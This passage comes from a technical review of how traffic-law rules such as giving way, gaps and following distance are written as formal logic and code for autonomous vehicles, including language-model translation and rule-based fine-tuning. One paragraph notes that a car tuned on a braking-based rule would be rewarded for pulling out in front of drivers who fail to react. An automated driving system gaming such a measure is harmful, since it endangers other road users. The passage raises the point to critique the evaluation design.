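The car's actual path was close to the nominal style, and the nominal verdicts are right in all three runs. But an outside tester often cannot tell which style a car has planned. A tester who assumed an aggressive manoeuvre would pass a car that came within a metre of a head-on collision, and one who assumed a relaxed manoeuvre would fail a car that overtook safely. The oncoming car kept a constant speed in every run, so the experiment did not test what happens when its driver brakes.

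A check at the start of the manoeuvre can also become out of date. Harper and colleagues analysed a video of a human driver who pulled out to overtake on a road that looked clear, before a dip and a slight bend revealed an oncoming vehicle. Their checks on the space between the two vehicles changed from pass to fail about six seconds into the manoeuvre, then briefly changed back because the image was poor and the vehicle small. A runtime monitor that acted on every change would have reversed its advice in the middle of an emergency.

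### Leaving the vague term open

Some projects translate the structure of a rule and leave its vague terms for others to define. Schwammberger and Alves wanted to express the "safe gap" in the British junction rules, which involves space as well as time. Their logic divides roads into segments and has an operator for one stretch of road directly following another, so a formula can describe a car, then some free road, then a free stretch of junction. The gap is safe if the free stretch of junction is at least as long as the car.

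On its own, this condition is far too weak. A car 4.5 metres long would need only 4.5 metres of empty junction, whether the next vehicle was approaching at 20 miles per hour or 60. A separate check tests for overlap between the ego vehicle's planned path and the space that other vehicles occupy or plan to occupy. Schwammberger and Alves compare announcing a planned path to setting a turn signal. Given Rule 170's warning about signals, though, the ego vehicle would still have to predict where a human driver was going.

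In this model, a pedestrian is either present or absent, and anyone crossing or about to cross counts as blocking the whole width of the road. The car has to decide beforehand who is about to cross.

A later paper, *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (Alves and Schwammberger, 2022), draws Rules 170 and 171 as flowcharts and converts them into *timed automata*, which are diagrams of states with clocks attached. At a junction, the car spends some time checking for pedestrians and other road users, then looks for a safe gap. If there is no gap, it repeats the checks. The paper gives the time limits as symbols without values, and it leaves the size of the gap open because that depends on the road surface, the weather and the car's brakes. This is a reasonable way to settle the order of events first, but nobody can test a car against the automata until someone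 fills in the values.

Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, left the car to interpret the vague terms. They analysed all 307 rules of the Highway Code by hand and wrote 313 rules in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. They left out rules that do not apply to self-driving cars, such as the advice against wearing tinted glasses in poor visibility, and split others into several parts. Their program, RoTRA, takes the car's beliefs and intentions as input and returns a list of actions labelled "must" or "should".

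Rule 226 requires headlights when visibility is seriously reduced, generally meaning that the driver cannot see for more than 100 metres. RoTRA represents this condition as a single belief that visibility is seriously reduced, and the manufacturer determines when the car holds that belief. One manufacturer could set the limit at 100 metres and another at 60, and both cars would comply fully. The program's output also includes vague duties. A car that has just left a foggy area gets instructions to switch off its fog lights and to show consideration for others, but Collenette and colleagues do not attempt to define consideration.

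RoTRA was tested in a simple simulation with three situations. A car that followed every instruction returned to the left lane after overtaking and waited for oncoming traffic before turning right. A car that followed only the "must" instructions obeyed the traffic lights, but it stayed in the overtaking lane and turned right in front of oncoming vehicles. The experiment was too small to yield violation rates, but it illustrates how a car can obey the encoded law and still drive badly.

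Logical English, a restricted form of English that software converts into Prolog, is meant to help programmers, who can easily misread a rule, work with lawyers, few of whom can read Prolog. Sartor and Wyner, in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, use it to make a vehicle at a junction give way to any pedestrian who is crossing or waiting to cross. The passage of Rule 170 that they translate covers only pedestrians crossing a road that the driver is turning into or out of, and their version leaves this condition out. Anyone who compares the two texts can spot the omission, which would be harder to find in a temporal formula. However, the notation does not define "waiting to cross".

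Sartor and Wyner found strict rules generally easier to represent than recommendations, which are often *open-textured*, meaning nobody can list in advance all the cases they cover. In *Mind the Gaps* (2025), Sartor, Wyner and Contissa add that an adequate translation may need extra rules for the common sense that human readers bring to the Code.

### When ordinary driving breaks the formula

Esterle and colleagues used their formulas to check recordings of people driving through merges in Germany and China. About 1 per cent of vehicles on the German road broke the rule on merging in turn, as did more than 2 per cent on the Chinese road. Drivers were closer than the safe distance to the vehicle ahead about 8 per cent of the time in Germany and 4 per cent in China. In both countries, roughly one lane change in four left less than the safe distance to the vehicle behind.

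The violation rate for lane changes depends on which moments are counted. The formula treats a lane change as a single instant, so the rate is close to zero when averaged over the whole recording, but a quarter when calculated only over the moments when the rule applied. A developer could truthfully report either figure, so a regulator should ask for the one limited to those moments.

It is unlikely that a quarter of these lane changes would have led to a conviction. Part of the explanation is that Esterle and colleagues included a one-second reaction time in the safe distance, which they say is why they found many more violations of the following-distance rule than Rizaldi and colleagues had. The formulas also came from German law, so the Chinese figures do not show how often drivers in China break Chinese law. Both recordings were of busy merges, where people accept smaller gaps than on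 an open road.

Esterle and colleagues note that a violation rate close to 100 per cent would probably indicate a mistake in the formula. A rate of 25 per cent is harder to interpret, because people may be driving badly or the formula may be stricter than the law. If the developer keeps the threshold, the car will refuse many gaps that people use and may wait a long time to merge. Lowering the threshold to match what people do would also make tailgating acceptable wherever it is common. To choose, the developer needs to know how often such lane changes lead to hard braking or collisions, which a compliance rate does not measure.

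### Translation by language models

Translating rules by hand is slow and has to be repeated when the law changes. Language models can draft a formula in seconds, but a substantial share of the drafts in published tests were wrong. In one project, TR2MTL, GPT-4 translated traffic rules into metric temporal logic with 72.91 per cent accuracy, according to the review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025).

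Zin and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to translate into Prolog twenty rules that German courts had derived from the solid white line on roads. The model got 12 right when it worked from ordinary language with 19 examples, and 11 right from a simplified, more logical English that should have been easier to translate. It got 15 right, the best result, when it had to identify who must do what, describe the traffic scene, write the code and then explain it. With only twenty rules, a lead of three is at most weak evidence that this method is better.

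Describing the scene helps fill in what traffic rules leave unstated, but it can also introduce errors. For a rule against overtaking in the oncoming lane, the model stated that a solid white line separates opposing flows of traffic. This was true of the road in question, but solid lines also mark the edge of the carriageway. If such a statement were added to a shared rule base, the code would still run, and a reviewer might not notice the mistake until a car misjudged a hard shoulder.

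Finding the right law for a situation is a separate task. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and asked a small language model, Qwen3-8B, which kinds of traffic scenario each one applied to. Without special training, the model found about 96 per cent of the correct scenario labels, but fewer than one in five of the labels it assigned were correct. It often linked provisions that merely mentioned traffic lights to intersections or crosswalks. The researchers then trained a short set of additional inputs for each of the 227 scenario categories. The model still found 95 per cent of the correct labels, and 76 per cent of the labels it assigned were correct. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, rose from 0.30 to 0.80.

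A car using the untrained model would have applied many irrelevant rules, and one using the trained model would still apply some. Jian and colleagues also had the model write driving requirements, which they scored by similarity to human-written versions. These scores are a weak test of legal accuracy because a requirement with one wrong number can still closely resemble the correct one.

GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-8B are well behind the best models of late 2026, which would probably make fewer mistakes. But the law contains no figure for "dense traffic", so even a better model would have to choose one, as the engineers did, and someone would have to notice that the figure did not come from the law.

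### Formal rules for training and checking learned drivers

Many driving systems learn from examples of driving instead of written rules, and they can pick up unlawful habits this way. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, used formal rules to correct this. Their model takes a camera image, the state of the car and a navigation instruction, and outputs throttle and steering. It first learned to imitate an automated expert in a simulator. In a second stage, it proposed four possible actions for each scene. For each one, a program projected the car's motion a short way ahead and checked it against the rules. An action scored +1 for each rule it satisfied and −1 for each it broke, with a penalty for departing from the expert's action.

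The checks covered three parts of the Highway Code: speed suited to the conditions, following distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. Here too, vague terms were replaced with numbers. For instance, the required following distance was a basic stopping distance multiplied by the largest of four factors, one each for traffic, visibility, road condition and vehicle type.

With the best training method, the share of checks passed rose from 92.9 to 97.6 per cent. Despite the high initial pass rate, the model never slowed down when it had to give way to a pedestrian before the second stage. Afterwards it did so in every test scene. On icy roads, its compliance with the speed rule rose from 43.6 to 100 per cent. Its score for following distance rose only from 0.75 to about 0.80, on a scale where +1 means full compliance and −1 means constant violation. Dagda and colleagues attribute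 this partly to the behaviour of the vehicle ahead, which the model does not control.

These results are encouraging but limited. The researchers graded the model with the same checks used to train it, so any fault in the checks would not lower its score. They also tested its predicted actions on about 3,600 held-out simulated images and did not let it drive. The best-scoring version braked in 38.7 per cent of the straight-ahead cases, compared with about 30 per cent for versions trained by two other methods. It accelerated in 4 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for the others. The reward did not directly favour completing the journey. A car that brakes more often also makes the drivers behind it slow down, which none of the three checks would record.

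Engineers can also use formal rules to check a learned driving system without retraining it. Sartor and Wyner propose a logic component that checks each action the system suggests before the car carries it out. Jian and colleagues built a compliance monitor that ran in a vehicle during field tests. Such a monitor works only if it classifies each situation correctly.

### Which rules translate well

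The easiest rules to translate depend only on the ego vehicle and fixed features of the road. Bans on crossing a solid centre line or driving in the wrong direction were among the first rules researchers wrote in temporal logic. Speed limits and red lights are similar, provided the car has an accurate map and detects the signal.

Rules about the distance or relative speed between two vehicles can also be translated into logic once someone has supplied the thresholds. The translation is only as good as those thresholds, which can be improved using a court ruling or accident data without changing the logic.

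Rules about what a driver should think or look at are harder to translate into logic. Rule 163 advises drivers to use their mirrors and not to assume that they can follow an overtaking vehicle. Harper and colleagues left such advice out because nobody can check it from the car's movements. The car would have to report what it had perceived and the order in which it had made its decisions, and the researchers found no standard for such reports. Duties to be considerate or to take reasonable care are harder still, since no measurement corresponds to them. A developer can test only for particular kinds of inconsiderate driving, such as turning across oncoming traffic.

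Right of way has proved difficult for a different reason. Esterle and colleagues described the rule as challenging because the behaviour of other vehicles is uncertain, and left it for future work. Of the four earlier projects they reviewed, only one had a concrete formula for right of way, and that formula could compare the ego vehicle with only one other vehicle at a time. Schwammberger and Alves wrote a temporal-logic formula for Rule 172, the duty to give way to traffic on the main road, but it contains "give way" as a single undefined term. A program cannot apply the formula until someone specifies how much the ego vehicle can make a driver on the main road slow down before it has failed to give way.

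## Three ways to write the rule formally, with numbers

To apply a duty to give way, a program needs a formula that defines when the ego vehicle makes another driver slow down. There are three natural ways to write one. A *braking rule* limits how hard the other car actually brakes. A *gap rule* sets the smallest gap into which the ego vehicle may pull out. A *comparison rule* limits how much harder the other driver brakes than she would have if the ego vehicle had waited. All three give the same result in easy traffic, but they can give different results at an ordinary junction.

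### A junction worked through

The ego vehicle is waiting at a give-way line to turn left onto the main road. A driver is approaching in the lane it will join, at 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 metres per second. The ego vehicle pulls out and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. She takes one second to react, then brakes at a steady rate *b* until the two cars are moving at the same speed. The initial gap must be large enough that the cars do not touch. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out the length of the cars and any safety margin, which would add several metres to every figure.

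During the first second she travels 13.4 metres and the ego vehicle travels 1 metre, so the gap shrinks by 12.4 metres. She is then 11.4 metres per second faster than the ego vehicle. That difference falls by 2 + *b* every second, because the ego vehicle is speeding up while she slows down. The distance she gains before the difference reaches zero is its square divided by twice the rate at which it falls, which gives:

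gap needed = 12.4 + 11.4² ÷ (2 × (2 + *b*))

| Her braking | Gap needed | Time until the speeds match | Her speed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 m | 6.7 s | 30 mph |
| 1 m/s² | 34 m | 4.8 s | 21 mph |
| 3 m/s² | 25 m | 3.3 s | 15 mph |

The smallest acceptable gap therefore nearly halves if the rule lets the ego vehicle count on the other driver braking firmly. If the ego vehicle accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared instead of 2, the gap that requires no braking grows from 45 metres to 60. If the other driver takes two seconds to react, the gap that relies on firm braking grows from 25 metres to 32, while the 45-metre gap stays the same because it doesn't depend on her reaction.

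We can also solve the equation for the braking that a given gap requires. With a gap of 40 metres, a driver doing 30 miles per hour has to brake at about 0.35 metres per second squared, which she could do by easing off the accelerator. A driver doing 40 has to brake at about 3.5, ten times as hard, even though the ego vehicle has done the same thing.

Turning onto a road is harder than crossing it. *SURE-Val* (2023), which looks for worst cases in urban driving, treats turning into another vehicle's path as the worst case at an intersection because the ego vehicle has to reach an adequate speed as well as get out of the way. A crossing car that has to move 8 metres to clear the approaching driver's lane needs 2.8 seconds at the same acceleration, and she covers 38 metres in that time. The gap it needs to avoid making her brake is therefore 7 metres shorter than if it were joining the road.

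No finite gap satisfies the literal rule, which forbids any slowing by the other driver, if she wants to travel faster than the ego vehicle. Suppose the ego vehicle accelerates to 30 miles per hour and stays there, while she wants to hold 40. She gains about 4.5 metres on it every second, so a gap of 500 metres lasts about 100 seconds. She then has to slow down, unless she overtakes or one of them turns off first.

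A time limit, which metric temporal logic allows, would make the rule workable, but the required gap would then depend on the limit chosen. If the ego vehicle must not make the other driver slow down within 10 seconds of pulling out, it needs a gap of about 90 metres. For 20 seconds, it needs about 135 metres. None of the legal texts specifies a period.

### The braking rule

The braking rule is the easiest to write down:

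*always* (the ego vehicle is pulling out → the other car's deceleration is at most *d*)

A test oracle needs only the other car's recorded speed to apply this version of the rule. A similar rule is already in use. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, translates the German rules on priority at junctions, and its formula for not endangering another vehicle includes a predicate called "causes braking". The predicate is true if the other car is no more than 15 metres behind the ego vehicle, measured along the other car's path, and is decelerating at 1 metre per second squared or more.

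The predicate includes no condition about causes, despite its name. A driver who brakes for a red light 12 metres behind the ego vehicle makes it true, even if she has not noticed the ego vehicle. The distance limit also excludes some of the clearest cases of forced braking. Suppose the ego vehicle pulls out 45 metres in front of a driver doing 30 miles per hour and stalls across her lane. She reacts after a second, makes an emergency stop at 6 metres per second squared and ends up about 17 metres short. The predicate was never true because she was never within 15 metres. Raising the limit to 50 metres would include her, but also many more drivers who were braking for other reasons.

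The limit on deceleration is just as open. Maierhofer and colleagues list their limit of 1 metre per second squared as a user-defined parameter, although they cite statutes and court decisions for the rule itself. *IntTrajSim* (2025), which tests simulated traffic at signalised intersections, classes braking as mild from 0.35 g (3.4 metres per second squared), hard from 0.47 g (4.6) and extreme above 0.62 g (6.1). The driver who had to brake at 3.5 in the junction example would be well over Maierhofer and colleagues' limit but at the bottom of the mild band in *IntTrajSim*. That band was meant for spotting dangerous braking, so a rule about courtesy would need a lower figure.

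The braking rule's worst fault, already seen in the case of the distracted driver, is that it permits a reckless manoeuvre if the other driver fails to brake. Suppose the ego vehicle crosses the main road 39 metres in front of a driver who is looking at her phone. It clears her lane after 2.8 seconds, and she passes about a metre behind it at 30 miles per hour. Her deceleration is zero throughout, so the ego vehicle gets the best possible score. If she had been attentive and braked, the same manoeuvre would have scored worse. Tuning a car to do well on this measure would therefore reward it for pulling out in front of drivers who do not react.

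Maierhofer and colleagues avoid part of this problem by adding two time conditions. The ego vehicle must not be in the area where the two paths cross if the other car will be there within 1 second, and it must not enter within half a second after the other car leaves. The driver with the phone arrives a small fraction of a second after the ego vehicle has gone, so the ego vehicle would violate their full formula. When they applied the formula to recordings from two German junctions, almost every vehicle complied. This is good evidence that the formula permits ordinary driving, but weaker evidence about whether it catches bad driving, which they tested using scenarios built by hand.

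The braking rule can also go wrong in simulation. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that neighbouring vehicles in older driving simulators follow recorded tracks and do not react to the ego vehicle. They brake at the same points whether the ego vehicle drives carefully or recklessly, so a braking rule gives the same result in both cases. The newer method makes the vehicles react, but its pedestrians still follow their recorded paths. If the other vehicle is on a fixed track, an oracle has to measure how close the two vehicles came instead of whether the other one braked. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) sorts runs by a form of time to collision and classes anything up to half a second as a near-crash.

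A planner, the part of the system that chooses the next manoeuvre, cannot use the braking rule directly, because nobody has braked yet. It has to predict the braking, and its method of prediction may determine in advance whether the rule is met. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) puts the German priority rule, including "causes braking", inside a planner that repairs unlawful trajectories. On recorded traffic, the planner found a lawful alternative in 75 per cent of the cases involving priority, whereas two rival methods found one in about a third. In the driving simulator tests, however, it assumed that other vehicles' acceleration would stay constant. A car approaching at a steady 30 miles per hour has zero acceleration, so in the forecast it never brakes, however late the ego vehicle pulls out. The braking condition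 cannot fail in that case, and only the conditions on timing and collisions can rule out the manoeuvre.

### The gap rule

The gap rule avoids waiting for a reaction:

*always* (the ego vehicle starts to pull out → the gap to the other car is at least *g*)

Both a planner and an oracle can apply this version, because everything in it can be measured when the car moves off. The verdict doesn't depend on whether the other driver happens to be paying attention. The whole difficulty is now in specifying *g*.

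For Rule 170, Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process*, reuse the condition that the free space must be at least as long as the ego vehicle. This is a very small value, and it ignores how fast other road users are approaching. The paper sketches a research programme and sensibly proposes checking such formulas by running simulations at the limits of whatever a proof assumes. Simulating one car approaching at 30 miles per hour would be enough to show that this gap is too short.

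The junction equation gives a better *g*, but the value depends on assumptions about the other driver. Setting *g* at 34 metres assumes that the other driver is doing 30 miles per hour, reacts within a second and will brake at 1 metre per second squared, and these assumptions can't be seen from the number alone. For overtaking, Harper and colleagues included the oncoming car's thinking and braking distances in the gap, using a formula they fitted to the Highway Code's table of stopping distances. At 30 miles per hour, the formula implies a driver who reacts in about 0.7 seconds and brakes at nearly 7 metres per second squared. If the ego vehicle at the junction relied on the other driver to respond this way, a gap of about 17 metres would be enough. But the Code's table is meant to show how much room a driver needs to stop in an emergency, so using it to set the gap would make emergency stops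 part of normal driving.

Measuring the gap in seconds is a common way to allow for speed. *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (2017) uses a simple policy of this kind as a comparison. The car divides each approaching vehicle's distance by its speed and starts to cross once the result has exceeded a threshold for two steps of a tenth of a second. The experiment scores the manoeuvre partly by how long the other traffic spends braking. A fixed number of seconds is not quite right for a car joining the road, because the car takes longer to reach a higher speed. To match the other driver's speed without making her brake, the ego vehicle needs a gap of 3.4 seconds at 30 miles per hour but 4.5 at 40.

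The most developed gap rule, Regulation 157 of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), is already in force. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads at up to 130 kilometres per hour. It begins with the same vague idea as the Highway Code, that a car may start to change lane only if an approaching vehicle "is not forced to unreasonably decelerate" because of it. The regulation then replaces "unreasonably" with numbers. The car should aim not to make the approaching vehicle slow down, particularly if the lane change is not urgent. If that vehicle does have to slow down, its deceleration must not exceed 3 metres per second squared, and the distance between the vehicles must never fall below what the automated car travels in one second.

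The regulation also specifies that the other driver starts to brake 1.4 seconds after the lane change begins, or 0.4 seconds after if the car's sensors had the full width of her vehicle in view for at least a second while the car was already drifting towards the line. The delay is presumably shorter in that case because she would have noticed the drift. An emergency lane change, made to bring the car to a safe stop, may require her to brake at up to 3.7 metres per second squared.

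Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of automated driving regulations on traffic flow*, write the requirement as a formula:

gap needed = speed difference × reaction time + speed difference² ÷ (2 × 3) + distance the automated car travels in 1 second

Apart from the last term, this is the junction equation for an ego vehicle that is not accelerating. An automated car doing 100 kilometres per hour needs a gap of about 43 metres to move into the path of a driver doing 130 if the shorter reaction time is used, and about 51 metres with the longer one. If its sensors detect nobody, it has to assume that a vehicle is just beyond their range and travelling at 30 kilometres per hour above the speed limit or at 160, whichever is lower. An automated car doing 110 on a road with a limit of 120 would therefore need sensors that reach about 56 metres behind it to change lane.

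Mattas and colleagues, mostly researchers at the European Commission, examined 7,832 lane changes on German motorways and found that drivers left a smaller gap than the regulation would require in 43 per cent of them. In dense traffic, lanes with many such changes also carried less traffic, but the recordings do not show whether the tight lane changes caused the congestion or resulted from it. When the researchers simulated one congested stretch, average speeds rose as more vehicles obeyed the gap rule, and the number of lane changes hardly fell. On this evidence, a strict gap rule need not keep automated cars stuck in the slow lane, at least when lane changes are optional. A car at a give-way line cannot continue without entering or crossing the traffic, so its wait depends on how often that traffic leaves a gap of the required size.

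A gap rule that uses the other driver's speed works only if the car can measure that speed in time. The World Forum has adopted an amendment that prohibits optional lane changes on roads where the car cannot both judge how fast another vehicle is approaching and cope with that speed, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025).

### The comparison rule

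The comparison rule comes closest to what "making someone slow down" means:

her hardest braking if the ego vehicle pulls out ≤ her hardest braking if it waits + *e*

Here *e* is a small allowance. If a driver was going to brake for a red light anyway, that braking no longer counts against the ego vehicle, because it appears on both sides of the inequality. The formula still has a loophole, since it compares only the hardest braking. If she would have braked at 2 metres per second squared for the light, the ego vehicle can make her brake just as hard several seconds earlier without violating the rule. Comparing her speed at every moment would close the loophole, but would need a more detailed account of what she would have done.

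A formula in temporal logic is true or false of a single drive. This inequality compares two drives, only one of which ever happens, so no log can show whether it holds. If the ego vehicle pulled out, an oracle can read the left side from the recording but must work out the right side. A planner has to work out both.

A simulator can run both cases. In the car-following experiment in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), the researchers copied the simulated world at a chosen instant, made the leading car brake in the copy, and let the follower react. They did this 4,200 times across 700 scenarios. The same method would work at a junction, with the ego vehicle pulling out in one copy and waiting in the other.

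The results depend on how the simulated follower drives. In a pilot run, the researchers used the default settings of the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for how drivers follow the car ahead. There were no contacts, because the default driver keeps such large gaps that nothing the leader did was dangerous. The researchers then sampled drivers ranging from timid to aggressive. Mattas and colleagues used the same model with its standard settings for the traffic in their simulation, which is a reason to treat the improvement in speeds with some caution.

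A planner can use a comparison rule if it has a model of the other driver. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) gave a simulated car such a rule. It models the human driver with a cost that rises when she has to go more slowly, brake uncomfortably or come too close to something. The car's "courtesy" penalty is her cost under its plan minus her cost in an alternative scenario, or zero if its plan leaves her better off. The planner multiplies this penalty by a weight and adds it to its own costs. With a low weight, the car cut in with a small gap and the human had to brake. As the weight rose, the car left more room, until she could keep her speed. In a left turn across her path, the selfish car went at once, while the courteous one waited in the middle of the junction.

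The choice of alternative world was obvious in those situations. Sun and colleagues also tried a case where it was not, in which a human driver turned right as the automated car came straight on from her left. They compared her cost with what it would have been in each of three alternative worlds.

| What the car does in the alternative world | What she does there | What the courteous car does in reality |
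|---|---|---|
| It is not on the road | Turns at once | Slows and lets her go first |
| It does whatever helps her most | Turns at once | Slows and lets her go first |
| It keeps its present speed | Slows down | Goes first |

The choice of alternative determined who went first, even though the formula, cars and junction were the same. None of the three alternatives accounts for who has priority. A rule about pulling out is somewhat more specific, because "if the ego vehicle had waited" states the alternative, but it does not specify how long the car waits or whether it pulls out behind her or in front of the next driver.

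Sun and colleagues also assumed that the car knows the human driver's cost function and that she makes the best response to whatever the car does. The planner can then calculate both sides of the comparison exactly. On a real road, it would have to estimate her cost function from a few seconds of her driving.

### The same manoeuvre under each rule

The table below applies all three rules to the car joining the road, with the same tolerance in each. The braking rule allows the other driver to brake at up to 1 metre per second squared, and the gap rule requires the corresponding gap of 34 metres. The comparison rule allows her to brake up to 1 metre per second squared harder than she would have if the ego vehicle had waited, judged by what she actually did.

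| What happens | Braking rule | Gap rule | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m gap; she is doing 30 mph and brakes at 0.35 m/s² | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 40 m gap; she is doing 40 mph and brakes at 3.5 m/s² | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 60 m gap; she is doing 30 mph and brakes at 2 m/s² for a red light | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 20 m gap; she is doing 30 mph, is looking at her phone and never brakes | Pass | Fail | Pass |

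In the last case she runs into the ego vehicle after 1.7 seconds, yet the ego vehicle still satisfies two of the three rules. It satisfies the braking rule because she does not brake. She would not have braked if the ego vehicle had waited either, so the difference used in the comparison rule is zero and that rule is satisfied too. A separate ban on collisions would catch this crash, but not the near miss at the crossing.

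To get the right verdict, the oracle has to replace her with an attentive driver. That driver would have needed to brake at about 6.6 metres per second squared, close to a car's limit on a dry road, and the ego vehicle fails by a wide margin. The comparison rule therefore needs a driver model even for the side of the inequality that describes what actually happened. The model also has to describe how a driver should react, rather than predict how this one did.

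The gap rule's mistake in the second case is simpler to fix. If the rule uses her measured speed instead of assuming 30 miles per hour, the gap needed for braking of 1 metre per second squared rises from 34 metres to 59, and the ego vehicle fails. After both repairs, the gap rule and the comparison rule agree in all four cases, because the comparison reduces to the junction equation when the modelled driver would have kept a steady speed. The two rules can still differ if she had another reason to brake, such as a red light, which a gap rule leaves out.

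### Pre-emption and shared causes

The comparison rule rests on the simplest test of cause, which lawyers call the "but for" test. An action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023), a paper on investigating the decisions of automated systems, sets a slightly stricter standard for the simplest case. The harm must occur whenever the action is taken and must not occur when it isn't. Both tests give odd results when there is more than one possible cause.

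Suppose a van in a side road opposite is also about to pull out. The ego vehicle goes first, the approaching driver brakes at 3 metres per second squared, and the van's driver sees that the road is blocked and waits. If the ego vehicle had waited, the van would have gone and the approaching driver would have braked just as hard. Because her braking is the same in both cases, the ego vehicle passes the comparison rule, although she plainly braked because of it. Philosophers use the term *pre-emption* for cases where one cause acts first and stops a backup cause from operating. A car that relied on the comparison rule could pull out freely at any junction where somebody else was about to do the same.

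The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl devised the best-known formal answer. Their account represents a situation as a set of variables, such as whether each vehicle pulls out and how hard the driver brakes, and equations that link them. According to *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), the core of the definition is roughly that an action is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, provided that certain other actions are held fixed as they actually were. A cause must also contain nothing superfluous.

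At the junction, the van actually stayed behind its line. If we hold that fixed and make the ego vehicle wait, the road is clear and she does not brake, so the ego vehicle's pulling out was a cause of her braking. The comparison rule gives the same answer if we keep the van at its line in the alternative world, even though its driver would have gone if the ego vehicle had waited.

Suppose instead that the ego vehicle and the van pull out together, and that either one alone would have made her brake at 3 metres per second squared. If either had waited, she would still have braked for the other, so neither is a cause under a "but for" test. Holding the other vehicle's action fixed does not change this result, because the other vehicle did pull out. Under the definition above, the two actions together are the cause, and each vehicle is part of it. To hold the ego vehicle responsible, an oracle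 therefore has to count being part of a shared cause as enough.

In another possible case, she would have braked at only 0.8 metres per second squared for either vehicle alone, but braked at 2 for both because together they left her less room. Each vehicle is then a cause of her going over a limit of 1. If the allowance is small, the ego vehicle breaks the comparison rule, even if the van pulled out a moment later and the ego vehicle could not have expected it. The definition identifies causes but does not divide the blame between them.

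Holding an action fixed can also implicate the wrong person. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution* describes a poisoning in which Halpern and Pearl's definition counts the person who supplied an antidote as a cause of the victim's death, because it holds a later act by the poisoner fixed. The paper calls this counter-intuitive and proposes a further condition to exclude it. In traffic, people constantly react to each other, so an oracle that holds one person's action fixed may keep a reaction while removing what prompted it.

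Some researchers have applied this account to traffic, mainly after crashes. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) applies it to the 2018 collision in which an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its model has one variable each for the actions of Uber, Volvo and the safety driver. In one alternative world Uber acts differently and there is no crash, so Uber's conduct was a cause. If the safety driver tries to prevent the crash and everything else stays the same, the crash still happens in the model, so the driver was not a cause and, on the paper's account, cannot be held accountable. That conclusion depends entirely on an equation in which the driver's attempt has no effect. Someone who thought earlier braking would have saved the pedestrian would write a different equation and reach the opposite conclusion by the same method.

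*'Put the Car on the Stand'* describes a way to query the automated system itself. An investigator starts from a record of what happened, picks the critical moments, and asks what the system would have decided if the circumstances had been different. This is feasible because the decision-making program still exists and can be queried. At the junction, an investigator could find out whether the ego vehicle would have waited if the approaching car had been doing 40. The investigator can't query the approaching driver's reflexes, so any claim about how she would have responded has to rest on an assumption about drivers like her.

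## What a system may assume about other road users

The most cautious assumption a developer can make about other drivers is that they might do anything their cars physically can. A developer could instead prepare only for lawful driving, for the worst behaviour that is reasonably foreseeable, or for the most probable behaviour. A developer could also treat other drivers' behaviour as a response to the automated vehicle. The choice largely determines how soon the automated vehicle can pull out into traffic and which crashes its designers have accepted as possible.

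### Physical limits and legal limits

A *reachable set* contains every position a vehicle could occupy at a future moment, given its present position and speed and the limits on how hard it can accelerate, brake and steer. A planner computes these sets for all nearby vehicles and accepts a manoeuvre only if the ego vehicle stays out of them throughout. The method doesn't predict what other drivers intend, so if the physical limits are right, the guarantee against collision covers drunk drivers as well as careful ones.

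The drawback is that the set of positions another driver could reach grows quickly. Suppose a driver is doing 30 miles per hour and can brake at 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at 3. After three seconds she could be 11 to 54 metres further on, and after five seconds 11 to nearly 105. If she is coming the other way on a two-lane road, she could also swerve across the centre line, so a planner that allowed for everything she could do would never drive past her. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car that has others on every side and can do nothing to ensure that none of them will hit it.

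Removing unlawful behaviour makes the sets much smaller. The system can then assume that the oncoming driver stays on her own side and that drivers facing a red light stop. Human drivers constantly make the same assumptions, since nobody could cross a junction on green at normal speed while allowing for every other driver to ignore the red. It also seems fair that people who break the rules should bear more of the consequences.

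The law is a poor guide to what other drivers are likely to do. Many drivers speed every day, although it is unlawful. An emergency stop for a child in the road is rare but lawful, so the law puts no useful limit on how hard the car ahead might brake. A planner that has excluded unlawful behaviour from the actions it considers possible for a driver can restore it once she breaks the law, for instance by doing 45 in a 30 limit. This helps only if the ego vehicle detects the offence before committing to a manoeuvre.

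### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known attempt to define a reasonable worst case. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors developed this model of safe driving at Mobileye to formalise the legal duty to take reasonable care. Sogokon and colleagues summarise it in five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as given and not taken, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

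The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum following distance:

distance = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² ÷ 2*b* − *u*² ÷ 2*B*

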